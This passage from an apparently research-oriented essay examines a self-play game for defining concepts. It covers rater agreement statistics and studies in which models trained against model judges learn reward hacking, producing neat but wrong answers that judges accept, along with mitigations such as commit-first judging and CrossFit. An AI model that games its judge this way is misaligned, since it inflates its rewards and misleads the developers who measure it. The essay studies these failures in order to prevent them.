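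Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. In their setup, which is close to the definition game, a proposer solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of their five debater–judge pairings. In all three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself.

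In the other two pairings, neither condition held. Without a critic, the judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and tended to summarise the debaters' claims instead. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also did not test subjects where no program can check the answer.

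Their second condition is a problem for the concept question. If a refuter claims that no clause of the definition covers the actor, the judge can check each clause. But to assess a claim that the student is lying, the judge can rely only on its own sense of the word "lying" and the arguments on each side. So debate should be most useful for the definition question and for finding gaps in a story, and least useful for the concept question, which causes the most trouble.

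The only one of these experiments whose questions had no right answers suggests the same thing. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. The researchers suspect that it was largely following its prior opinions. But some of the dilemmas had a fairly obvious answer, and a good judge would be consistent about those too, so nobody can separate the two explanations without right answers to check against.

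In that experiment, when the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second in every pairing but one. If the refuter presents a case and the proposer replies, the proposer would have that advantage. Having both write their statements at the same time would remove it. The debaters also tended to choose the side that suited the judge's described personality, even when they had earlier favoured the other side. A refuter could likewise choose its cases to suit the judge.

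It is unclear whether the proposer should be allowed to reply. Elasky and colleagues found that replies after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference, and a definition, a counterexample and a ruling already match their shorter format of answer, critique and judgment. But their judges' most damaging mistake was endorsing wrong solutions, which the critic gave them reason to doubt. Opus makes the opposite mistake with definitions by siding with the critic too often, so a defence might help more there. Kenton and colleagues found that a round of rebuttal could make up for a weaker judge in mathematics. They also had to limit the length of critiques, because otherwise the critic won almost every time. Nobody seems to have tested whether a defence improves rulings on counterexamples to definitions.

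### Is disagreement a mistake?

So far the raters' verdicts have served as the standard, but the raters often disagreed. Drucker and Mahowald measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One pair of raters agreed on 78% of cases, but their kappa was only 0.34 because both rejected most counterexamples and would have agreed on about two thirds of cases by chance.

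Across the ten pairs of raters, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, with an average of 0.27. Opus's kappa with individual raters ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, with an average of 0.33. By this measure, Opus agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa with the raters' majority verdict was 0.42 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.59), but this overstates its agreement with individual raters because a majority vote evens out their quirks. Opus also accepted more cases than the raters did. Kappa partly corrects for that difference, but a reward based on Opus's rulings would not.

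Two of the disputed cases show different kinds of disagreement. One dispute, over whether the children's make-believe is a game, is about the concept question. Opus counted it as a game, citing psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. Four of the five raters did not, though the fifth found that classification plausible.

The other case concerned the definition "to accuse is to say someone did something wrong". A mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted this as a counterexample. A fourth thought the mother was accusing the child and the definition covered it. The fifth found the definition ambiguous. It might require the speaker only to mention something that is in fact wrong, or to say that it is wrong. The mother does the first and arguably not the second, so this dispute is at least partly about the definition question.

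One response is that some raters are mistaken in such disagreements. The milk case supports this, since a clearer definition might lead the raters to agree. The make-believe case might too, because anyone who accepts a definition of games, such as the one the philosopher Bernard Suits defended, can use it to work out which raters were wrong. On this view, the developer should estimate the right verdict as reliably as possible, by adding raters, giving them more time or taking a majority vote.

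Alternatively, some cases may have no right verdict. Wittgenstein thought that games have no set of conditions common to them all, only overlapping resemblances. If he was right, competent speakers could know everything about the children's make-believe and still disagree about whether it is a game, without anyone being wrong. Rewarding one side in such a case would train the proposer to draw a sharp line where the concept has none.

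The choice affects the reward. The table applies three rules to cases that all five raters judged, including the stressed poker player who isn't having fun.

| Case | Raters who accepted it | Majority vote | Share of raters | Abstain unless four agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker player | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Milk left out | 3 of 5 | 1 | 0.6 | No ruling |
| Make-believe | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

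A majority vote makes sense if the disagreements are mistakes. Rewarding the refuter by the share of raters who accept its counterexample keeps more information and suits either view, but it can favor borderline cases over clear ones. A refuter that attempts clear counterexamples and succeeds 30% of the time averages 0.3, while one that reliably splits the raters evenly would average 0.5. Abstaining on disputed cases removes that incentive, but it would also exclude the cheating student and much of what philosophers find interesting about lying. If an abstention counted as 0, the refuter would learn to avoid disputed cases, so it would be better to leave them out of the comparison between attempts.

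If some cases really have no right verdict, a good definition should be unclear where the concept is unclear. To reward this, a developer could ask one set of readers whether the definition applies to a case and another set whether the concept does. Let $q$ be the share who think the definition applies and $h$ the share who think the concept does. The refuter could then earn $|h - q|$, which equals the original $J$ for clear cases. If half of one set think the student is lying and half of the other think the definition covers him, the refuter earns nothing, because the definition is as unclear as the concept. Using two sets of readers for every case would be expensive, and the rule assumes that readers disagree because the concept is unclear, not because they are careless.

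### A dataset of rated arguments

Cooper and colleagues' dataset offers some evidence about how much disagreement is carelessness. It contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and AI safety. Six people produced 1,458 ratings between them, though one of them, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every critique. The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

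- centrality, or how badly the text would suffer if the claims under attack were false
- strength, or how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness, or how much of what the critic writes is true
- clarity, or how well a careful reader can pin down the meaning
- dead weight, or how much of the critique is beside the point
- single issue, or whether the critique sticks to one objection
- an overall rating

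Centrality and strength are hard to separate, so Cooper and colleagues use their product, which measures how far the critique refutes the whole text. Their main score for comparing two sets of ratings adds up the differences $\Delta$ between them:

$$0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|.$$

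The score measures the difference between two sets of ratings, and 0 means they are identical. For critiques too unclear to assess, only the clarity and overall ratings count toward it. Three other raters differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 to 0.159 on average. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed by 0.204 to 0.211 on the same critiques. It was worse than another expert, but not by a huge margin, and newer models may have closed the gap.

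The researchers also tested how discussion affects ratings. Four of them rated the same 52 critiques independently, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Each person's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 on average, and their ratings after discussion differed by 0.058 to 0.069. Some of this convergence may be due to social pressure, despite the instructions. But Cooper's gap fell from 0.123 to 0.077 when she rechecked her own ratings before any discussion, which suggests that many of her first ratings contained mistakes she could find alone. She could also consult model judges' ratings while rechecking, though she felt they helped little.

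Large disagreements arose most often because raters read the text or the critique differently, or because they differed on how much detail a refutation needs. Nearly all of these disagreements shrank once the raters talked. This supports the view that much disagreement is error, and suggests that a developer who abstains after one quick vote would discard many cases that a second look could settle.

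Three large disagreements remained after the meetings, and one involved something very like a counterexample to a definition. According to the text being critiqued, only active interference by others can make a person unfree, so a lack of money or ability does not. The critic compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Both face the same limits all their lives, and the critic finds it odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. The four raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They understood the case but disagreed about how compelling it was. A game made up only of such cases would probably produce more lasting disagreement than the dataset as a whole.

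The rubric contains rules that an adjudicator of counterexamples could use. If a text has several plausible readings, raters give most weight to the one on which the critique does worst. This would protect a proposer that writes vague definitions, so a developer would need to add a penalty for vagueness. For claims about what is intuitive, raters combine their own reaction with a guess at what the average person would think. Appeals to authority add nothing to a critique's strength. This rule would discount Opus's reference to psychologists in the make-believe case, although how people ordinarily use "game" is surely relevant to what the word means.

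The dataset is small for training a judge, and a model could score well by recognising style, because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. The dataset is more useful as a test, since a judge that accepts the objection about Aunt Dahlia should not be used to assign rewards. But most of the critiques are not counterexamples to definitions, so a good score would not guarantee good rulings in the game.

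A better test would apply Cooper and colleagues' procedure, including the rechecking, to counterexamples of the kind Drucker and Mahowald collected. It would need far more than 60 cases, from late rounds as well as early ones. A developer would need close to 400 accepted cases to estimate, within five percentage points, how often people agree with a judge's acceptances. At 5 to 15 minutes each, these would take one expert between 33 and 100 hours, which is feasible even for a small research group.

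## What happens when the players are trained against a model judge?

A judge model can be good enough to measure how well models play and still be a bad source of reward. When Opus 4.5 rated the counterexamples in Drucker and Mahowald's study, the models that had written them gained nothing from its mistakes. A refuter trained on the judge's ratings is rewarded for bad counterexamples that the judge accepts, so it learns to write them.

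Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad counterexamples. In a one-off test, this inflates the refuter's score slightly. But if a refuter writes 20 bad counterexamples to a sound definition during training, there is about a 64% chance that the judge accepts at least one, because $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. Training then reinforces the counterexamples the judge accepted. The reward rises while performance on the real task does not, which researchers call reward hacking.

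### Self-play against a judge in school mathematics

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured the effect of training against a model judge on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The problems have known answers, which Zhou hid from both the model and the judge and used only to check what training had done.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion weights, both answered the questions and judged the answers. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and graded them without seeing the correct answers. It was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou switched off the model's long reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers that the judge could mistakenly accept.

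On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 during training, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. As a control, Zhou used the answer key as the reward and kept the rest of the method the same. The judge's pass rate then stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about three points, so the inflation came from the judge's rewards and not from the training method.

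The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they were harder to spot. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic. Judges not used in training also accepted them.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |
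| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run in which the panel performed best. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

In the previous section, a unanimous panel of three judges with Opus's error rates and independent mistakes would have accepted only 10% of bad counterexamples. Zhou's panel did worse, mostly because training had made each judge accept so many wrong answers. The judges' mistakes were not independent, but independent judges with the same individual error rates would still have passed 47% of the wrong answers. Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

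Reward hacking did not appear every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two. The effect was also weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which judged its own answers more strictly.

Selecting outputs can cause the same problem without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and kept the one its judge ranked highest. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points with one program per problem and by 59 points with 16 to choose from, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A developer who generates many counterexamples and keeps the one the judge ranks highest could run into this problem before training starts.

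### How large the gap can grow

Zhou derives a limit on how far a judge's pass rate can exceed the truth. Let $t$ be the share of answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge passes $1-m$ of the correct answers and $f$ of the wrong ones, so

$$\text{pass rate} = t(1-m) + (1-t)f.$$

Subtracting the true share $t$ gives the gap:

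$$\text{gap} = (1-t)f - tm \;\le\; 1-t.$$

The inequality is nearly trivial, since $f$ cannot exceed 1 and $m$ cannot be negative. It is interesting because self-play came close to the limit. With accuracy at about 0.20, the gap could be at most 0.80, and it averaged 0.735 over the three runs.

The limit also explains why the gap stayed small when the model was usually right. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it answered 84% of a related set of questions correctly before self-play, and the gap after self-play was 0.09 out of a possible 0.16. The judge was still unreliable in this setting. It accepted 54% of the wrong answers, and the gap was small only because there were so few of them. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model started at 89%, the judge was slightly too strict and the gap was −0.04.

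If the human raters are right, a refuter of definitions would start with a judge that is already much too lenient. On Drucker and Mahowald's rated cases, Opus accepted 60% and the raters accepted 32%, a gap of 28 percentage points. Training could raise the refuter's acceptance rate with Opus to 100% while the share that people would accept stayed at 32%, which would widen the gap to 68 points.

This problem also gets worse as the proposer improves, because good counterexamples to its definitions become rarer, so $t$ falls and the limit rises. The refuter can earn a reward against a perfect definition only when the judge makes a mistake.

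### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that the order in which the judge works greatly affects how many wrong answers it accepts. Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers produced by self-play when told only to solve each problem itself before grading and to reject the answer if uncertain. In commit-first judging, it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was grading, and the answer passed only if the two matched. False acceptance fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the answer it was grading throughout. Both figures come from a sample of 128 questions. Hiding that answer until the judge had finished its own worked about equally well on the full test set.

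The reason is simple if the judge really does reach its answer independently. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

$$f \le 1 - (\text{the judge's own accuracy}).$$

With reasoning allowed, Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems, so an independent judge should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The actual rate of 71.9% is far higher, which shows that the judge relied on the answer it was supposed to check, regardless of its instructions.

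Zhou then repeated the self-play with a reward from the judge that answered without seeing the candidate. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The reward prevented the hacking, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly level.

The remedy works only if the judge can do the task. On the programming problems, writing a solution first helped an 8-billion-weight judge, whose gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23, but slightly hurt a 1.7-billion-weight judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved the problems first had 2,048 tokens while the ordinary judge had 256, so the extra reasoning may account for some of the improvement. Zhou's method also requires a final answer that a program can match exactly.

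### When the answer key shares the mistake

A developer could try to avoid judges by running code to get the answers, but a model may have written that code. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) examines what happens when that model has misunderstood something.

Researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to read "at most $n$" as "less than $n$". Asked how many of the prices 4, 9 and 12 are at most 9, it usually answered one instead of two. The model then made its own training tasks. For each task, it wrote a one-sentence description, a program to carry it out and a list of numbers to run it on. The program's output became the answer key. The model then attempted each task eight times using only the description and the list, and was trained on the attempts that matched the key.

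Training against this answer key could not correct the planted error, because the programs that produced the key contained it too. In the three batches that Chauhan and colleagues checked, all 1,302 programs counted only values below the limit. After three rounds of training, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time. The researchers then replaced the key with outputs from programs that the original model, without the planted error, wrote for the same descriptions. Accuracy rose to between 23% and 58% in four runs. One of these ran for six rounds and reached 88%.

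Running code worked much better for mistakes about code itself. The original model tended to answer that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds it to 54. It made this kind of mistake 61% of the time, and training on executed programs cut that to 4%. Running a program shows what it does, but not whether that is what an English description asks for. Formalised definitions, discussed in the previous section, have the same limitation.

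Chauhan and colleagues describe three gates that a task must pass to correct a false belief directly:

- **Generation:** the model has to write a task on which the belief gives the wrong answer.
- **Key:** the answer key has to contradict the belief, and to be right.
- **Passage:** the model has to match the key in at least one of its eight attempts, but not in all of them, because this training method discards tasks that the model always or never solves.

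A second planted error was hard to remove at the passage gate. The model had learned to count from zero when asked for "the $k$-th smallest" number, so it gave the third smallest when asked for the second. The replacement key was mostly right, but the model made this mistake in nearly every attempt, so it had almost no correct attempts to train on. In one run, six rounds reduced the error rate only from 100% to 96%. In another, the rate suddenly began to drop and fell to 61%, and the researchers do not know why.

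Correcting the model's reading of "at most" had a side effect. All but 4 of the 10,924 training tasks used lists that contained the limit itself, so the model learned to count one more value than before, and it often did this even when the limit was missing. In one answer, it counted a price of 17 as "at most 16". In the six-round run, such overcounting rose from 7% to 46% of answers on lists without the limit. The old misreading had caused no errors on those lists, because "less than 16" and "at most 16" give the same count when no price is exactly 16. Testing only on lists with the limit would have shown almost complete success.

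Chauhan and colleagues tried to get the missing tasks by asking the model for lists without the limit. None of the 2,061 tasks they could check had such a list. Instead, the model often changed the description so that the misreading became correct, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count". The original model also did this, but it produced the requested kind of list 27% of the time.

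### Filtering the tasks

A developer can also control which tasks enter training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared this with changing the reward. Their proposer wrote short Python programs, and their solver predicted what each would print. A filter admitted a program only if it ran and produced the same output twice.

Some experiments rewarded the solver for predicting the true output, and others rewarded it more when its answers agreed with one another. If 12 of its 16 attempts gave the same answer, for example, each of those 12 earned $12/16 = 0.75$, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers also varied whether the proposer's reward used the true outputs or the ones it claimed. They repeated the experiments in a simple arithmetic language in which every valid expression has exactly one answer. The table gives final test accuracy.

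| Solver's reward / proposer's reward | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Simple language, filter on | Simple language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outputs / true outputs | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Agreement / true outputs | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Agreement / claimed outputs | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Without the filter, the solver rewarded for agreement soon began giving the same answer every time, whether or not it was correct. In Python, even a reward based on true outputs failed, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output changed from one run to the next. This did not happen in the simple language, where such programs cannot exist.

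With the filter on, the solver improved when rewarded for agreement alone. This is encouraging for subjects without an answer key, but a reward for agreement can only reinforce what a model already tends to say. The reward presumably worked here because the solver's most common answer to a clean program was usually right.

When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that the filter should have rejected, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy stayed at 0.67, so the damage was easy to miss. At 40%, test accuracy fell to 0.004.

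They also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, the solver collapsed faster with a proposer that used the true outputs than with a proposer that used its own claims. They attribute this to the grounded proposer's cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared answer. If they are right, improving one player while the other learns from a bad signal can speed up the collapse.

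### Errors that the two players share

The filter does not stop two players from agreeing on a false answer to a clear question. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in models that search for information before answering. The proposer read a document and wrote a question with an answer. The solver tried the question five times, and the proposer received the highest reward when only one attempt matched its answer.

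If the proposer's answer was wrong, the solver trained on the mistake. Both models could then make the same mistake on later questions from the same document, and the system counted that as agreement. Chen and colleagues call this "co-cheating", though it doesn't require any intent to cheat. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the two gave the same wrong answer in 0.4% of comparisons in the first round and 6.1% by the third. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

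Asking the same model to check each answer six more times reduced false agreement only a little, to 5.7% and 7.2%. The researchers' method, CrossFit, divides the documents into two groups, trains a separate scoring model on each, and uses each model to score only questions from the group it wasn't trained on. This cut false agreement to 3.0% and 3.7%, and the average score on seven outside tests was more than eight points higher than with the original method.

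The division has to follow the source of the error, which here is the document. A separate scorer trained on the same documents did not help, and dividing individual questions at random helped only modestly, because questions from one document ended up in both groups. CrossFit also cannot remove mistakes that both scoring models learned in their original training. To measure these results, Chen and colleagues had another model, GPT-6 Astra, check the answers against the source documents. It left about one in seven comparisons unresolved.

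### Judging the bare case

All four works are preprints. The models they trained had at most 14 billion parameters, and the tasks had answers researchers could look up, compute or check against a document. None of the tasks involved definitions. Larger judges may be harder to fool, but Opus 4.5 accepted many bad counterexamples even though no refuter had trained against it.

Commit-first judging could still suit the definition game, because a ruling on a counterexample already divides into separate questions. One call to the judge would present only the case, without the definition, the refuter's argument or any sign of which verdict the refuter wanted. For the cheating student, the judge would read about the exam, the dean and the denial, and say whether the student lied. A second call would ask whether the case meets the definition's conditions, without naming the concept. A program would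 then compare the two answers, and the counterexample would succeed if they differed.

This should stop the refuter from winning through a persuasive argument. It might also reduce the judge's tendency to agree with critics, which Claude Opus 4 showed when it accepted the confident objection about Aunt Dahlia. Nobody knows how many of Opus 4.5's generous rulings come from this tendency. An easy test would be to show it Drucker and Mahowald's 60 rated cases again in this format and see whether its verdicts move closer to the raters'. Some verdicts probably wouldn't change, since Opus 4.5 may count children's make-believe as a game no matter who asks.

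The method also removes information that could help the judge. A refuter's argument may point out a detail the judge has missed, and discussion helped Cooper and colleagues' expert raters to converge. As a compromise, the judge could read the argument after committing to a verdict, but change that verdict only if it can name a fact in the story that it had overlooked. This exception would need testing too, because it would give the refuter an incentive to argue persuasively about overlooked facts.

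The refuter can still influence a judge that never sees its argument, because the refuter writes the case. In Zhou's experiment, the questions came from a fixed set and the model controlled only the answers. A refuter can choose a scenario and wording that make a favorable verdict more likely. For example, it might write that the student "brazenly told the dean a falsehood", which pushes the judge toward calling him a liar. Another model could first rewrite each case in neutral language, but the refuter could still search for scenarios that the judge gets wrong. The judge's average accuracy on ordinary cases therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate on the cases it sees in training.

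Yes-or-no verdicts also give less protection than numerical answers. Zhou's commit-first judge could solve a problem wrongly and still reject a wrong answer, because two mistakes seldom produce the same number. With definitions, if the case is not a real counterexample and the second call is correct, any mistake about whether the student lied makes the two answers differ, so the judge accepts the bad counterexample.

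Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested a simpler safeguard, giving the judge explicit criteria. Nine models judged pairs of answers in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. They chose the better answer 36% to 54% of the time without criteria and 64% to 84% of the time with them. The pairs were chosen to be misleading, and nobody trained a model to exploit the judges. A list of criteria would be easy to add to the game, but it could not supply a correct verdict about the student.

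### Shared views about a concept

Suppose the proposer, the refuter and the judge all assume that lying requires an intention to deceive, and suppose Carson is right that it doesn't. A correction could fail at any of the three gates. The refuter may never think of a bald-faced lie. If it does, the judge may rule that the student is not lying, so the key contains the same mistake. And if the judge rules that the student is lying, every repair the proposer attempts may still require an intention to deceive, which leaves it nothing to learn from.

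Chauhan and colleagues had planted the error themselves, so they could get past the key gate with a model they knew did not have it. A developer who suspects a mistaken view of lying has no model known to be free of it. Judges from different companies may disagree usefully, but they have learned from much of the same text. If that text leads them all to the same wrong verdict, neither a panel nor commit-first judging would reveal the mistake. People can provide an independent check, though their intuitions may also be wrong.

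CrossFit would help only with errors that arise during training. A frozen judge cannot learn new mistakes from the players, so the developer would need CrossFit only if the judge were also trained on the game. The developer would then have to keep related material in the same group. If two chains about lying used the same bald-faced lie, putting them in different groups would not keep the groups separate, and a chain about deceiving might carry over the same assumptions.

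A model-judge version of Pu and colleagues' filter would admit only cases on which the judge gives the same verdict several times. That would remove muddled stories and many borderline ones. But the judge can give the same wrong verdict about the student every time, whereas a Python output that stays the same is correct.

The side effect of correcting "at most" is another reason to check every repair against old cases, including those that the definition handled correctly. People, or at least a different model, should write some of these cases. Otherwise, when asked for a story about a speaker who does not intend to deceive, the refuter might write one in which he plainly does and add a sentence saying he does not. Chauhan and colleagues' model did something similar when it changed the description instead of the list.

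Finally, a developer has to notice when training goes wrong. Zhou could tell because accuracy on the hidden answer key stayed level while the judge's pass rate climbed. Philosophy has no such key, so the nearest substitute is to have people rate a fresh sample of accepted counterexamples at regular intervals, without knowing which stage of training they came from. If the judge accepts more and more while the raters accept no more than before, the refuter is probably learning to fool the judge. Each check would take about as much expert time as the test of a judge proposed in the previous section. Because the refuter's style changes as it trains, a good result on an early check would be weak evidence of a good result on a later one.

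## Does the sequence of definitions settle or go round in circles?

A chain of definitions can go round in circles even when every counterexample in it is sound. Suppose the adjudicator agrees with Carson that the cheating student is lying, and the proposer sees only the current definition and the latest case. The models' weights stay fixed. (Training can also make the players themselves cycle, but that is a separate problem.) The chain might run like this:

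1. The definition is "to lie is to say something you believe to be false". The refuter brings up the actor, and the proposer adds an intention to deceive.
2. The refuter brings up the student, who lies without intending to deceive anyone. The proposer removes the intention.
3. The definition is now the same as in step 1, so the refuter brings up the actor again.

Each repair handles the latest case by undoing the repair before it. Two players who always answered the same definition in the same way would repeat this cycle forever. Language models vary their answers, so a real chain could leave the cycle by chance, but it could also return to it later. The conditions that appeared and disappeared in Drucker and Mahowald's chains may be partly due to such cycles.

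Keeping both cases breaks the cycle, because neither definition gets both of them right:

| To lie is to ... | Actor (not lying) | Student (lying) |
|---|---|---|
| say something you believe to be false | Wrong | Right |
| say something you believe to be false, intending to deceive | Right | Wrong |
| assert something you believe to be false | Right | Right, if his denial is an assertion |

A proposer that has to satisfy both cases must look for another definition, such as the one in the last row.

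### How many counterexamples it can take

Suppose there are $N$ candidate definitions, one of them is correct, and every counterexample is true. Suppose also that the proposer remembers all the cases and proposes only definitions that agree with them. Each counterexample then eliminates at least the definition it was aimed at and never eliminates the correct one, so after at most $N-1$ counterexamples, only the correct definition is left.

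*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies this kind of exchange. A learner makes an "equivalence query" by proposing a definition, and a teacher either accepts it or gives a counterexample. With $N$ possible definitions, the learner sometimes can't guarantee finding the right one with fewer than $N-1$ counterexamples. For example, if a concept applies to exactly one of 1,000 objects and the learner has to guess which, the teacher can answer every wrong guess by pointing out that the concept doesn't apply to the guessed object. This rules out only that guess, so the learner may need 999 counterexamples.

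The learner can go much faster if it can propose a definition that isn't on the list. The proposed definition counts a case as an instance of the concept when more than half of the remaining definitions do. Any counterexample rules out at least half of the remaining definitions, so the learner needs at most $\log_2 N$ counterexamples. With 1,000 candidates, that means 9 instead of 999. In the guessing game, only one definition covers each object, so the majority vote is that the concept applies to nothing, and the only possible counterexample is the right object.

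But a majority vote is rarely what people want from a definition. "Something is a lie if most of the remaining definitions count it as one" doesn't explain anything. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vote may also be incoherent. If the remaining candidates rank three things as ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority puts A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not a ranking.

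Taking the vote is also impractical when the list is long. A vocabulary of 1,000 words yields $10^{60}$ strings of 20 words. The majority method would need at most 199 counterexamples to find the right definition, but no computer could evaluate $10^{60}$ definitions.

When every candidate definition is a set of conditions that must all hold, Angluin describes a simpler method, which starts with all the conditions and, after each counterexample, deletes the ones that the case fails to meet. This gives the same answers as the majority vote without listing the definitions. Applied to lying, it might start with four conditions: the speaker asserts something, believes it to be false, intends to deceive, and the assertion is false. The case of Sartre's prisoner, who accidentally tells the truth, removes the last condition, and the case of the student removes the intention to deceive. This leaves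 the definition "to lie is to assert something you believe to be false".

Each counterexample shortens the definition, so there can't be more counterexamples than conditions. Drucker and Mahowald found up to 16 conditions for a single concept, which could form 65,536 different definitions, but this method would need at most 16 counterexamples. Their definitions grew instead of getting shorter. The proposer here never puts a condition back, so it can't go in circles even if it forgets the old cases. All of this depends on starting with the right conditions. If nobody had thought of assertion, the method would end up with "say something you believe to be false", and the actor would be a counterexample to that too.

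How quickly other methods work depends on who chooses the counterexamples. In the guessing game, a wrong guess and the truth disagree about only two objects, the guessed one and the right one. A teacher who picked between them at random would reveal the answer after two counterexamples on average. Braverman and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases where the choice of counterexample is "symmetric", meaning that it would be the same if the proposed definition and the correct one swapped places. A learner that picks its proposals well then needs, on average, a number of counterexamples at most proportional to $\log_2 N$, even if it proposes only definitions from the list.

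A refuter's choice of cases is symmetric if it goes through a fixed list and returns the first case that the definition gets wrong, so a bank of labelled cases in a fixed order would be enough. A refuter that earns a point for every win has no incentive to choose cases this way. It could keep finding small objections that rule out little besides the current wording.

### Program synthesis with a short memory

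Computer scientists use the same loop to write programs. In counterexample-guided synthesis, one program, the synthesizer, proposes a candidate, and a verifier looks for an input on which it fails. If the verifier finds one, the synthesizer tries again. Jha and Seshia (2014) explain in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that the loop is certain to end with a correct program if there are finitely many candidates, but may never end if there are infinitely many.

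At each step, their synthesizer remembers only its current candidate and the verifier's latest response. They asked whether better counterexamples could make up for this limited memory. Always giving the smallest counterexample, by some fixed ordering of the inputs, made no difference to which classes of program the synthesizer could learn. Another rule required each counterexample to be smaller than some correct example the synthesizer had already seen. This let it learn some classes that it otherwise couldn't, but it could no longer learn some others.

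A follow-up paper, *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015), shows that the second rule handicaps a learner with unlimited memory but can help one with limited memory. I think the comparison with definitions is limited, since stories about liars have no natural order of size. But it suggests that a proposer with limited memory might benefit from cases that closely resemble ones it already handles, such as the same student making the same denial to a dean who doesn't know he cheated.

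Unlimited memory guarantees progress only if the proposer rejects every definition that fails an old case. Drucker and Mahowald's players could read the history, but nothing checked their repaired definitions against it, which may be one reason the history didn't help.

### If some verdicts are wrong

Full memory becomes dangerous when the adjudicator makes mistakes. The correct definition agrees with the correct verdict on every case, so a single wrong verdict in the archive eliminates it. If each accepted counterexample carries a wrong verdict with probability $e$, independently of the others, the correct definition survives $n$ of them with probability

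$$(1-e)^n.$$

| Accepted counterexamples | $e = 0.01$ | $e = 0.05$ | $e = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 | below 0.0001 |

With an error rate of 5%, the chain has a 40% chance of rejecting the right definition within ten counterexamples. It then continues, because the proposer moves on to other definitions, all of them wrong, and the refuter can keep refuting them.

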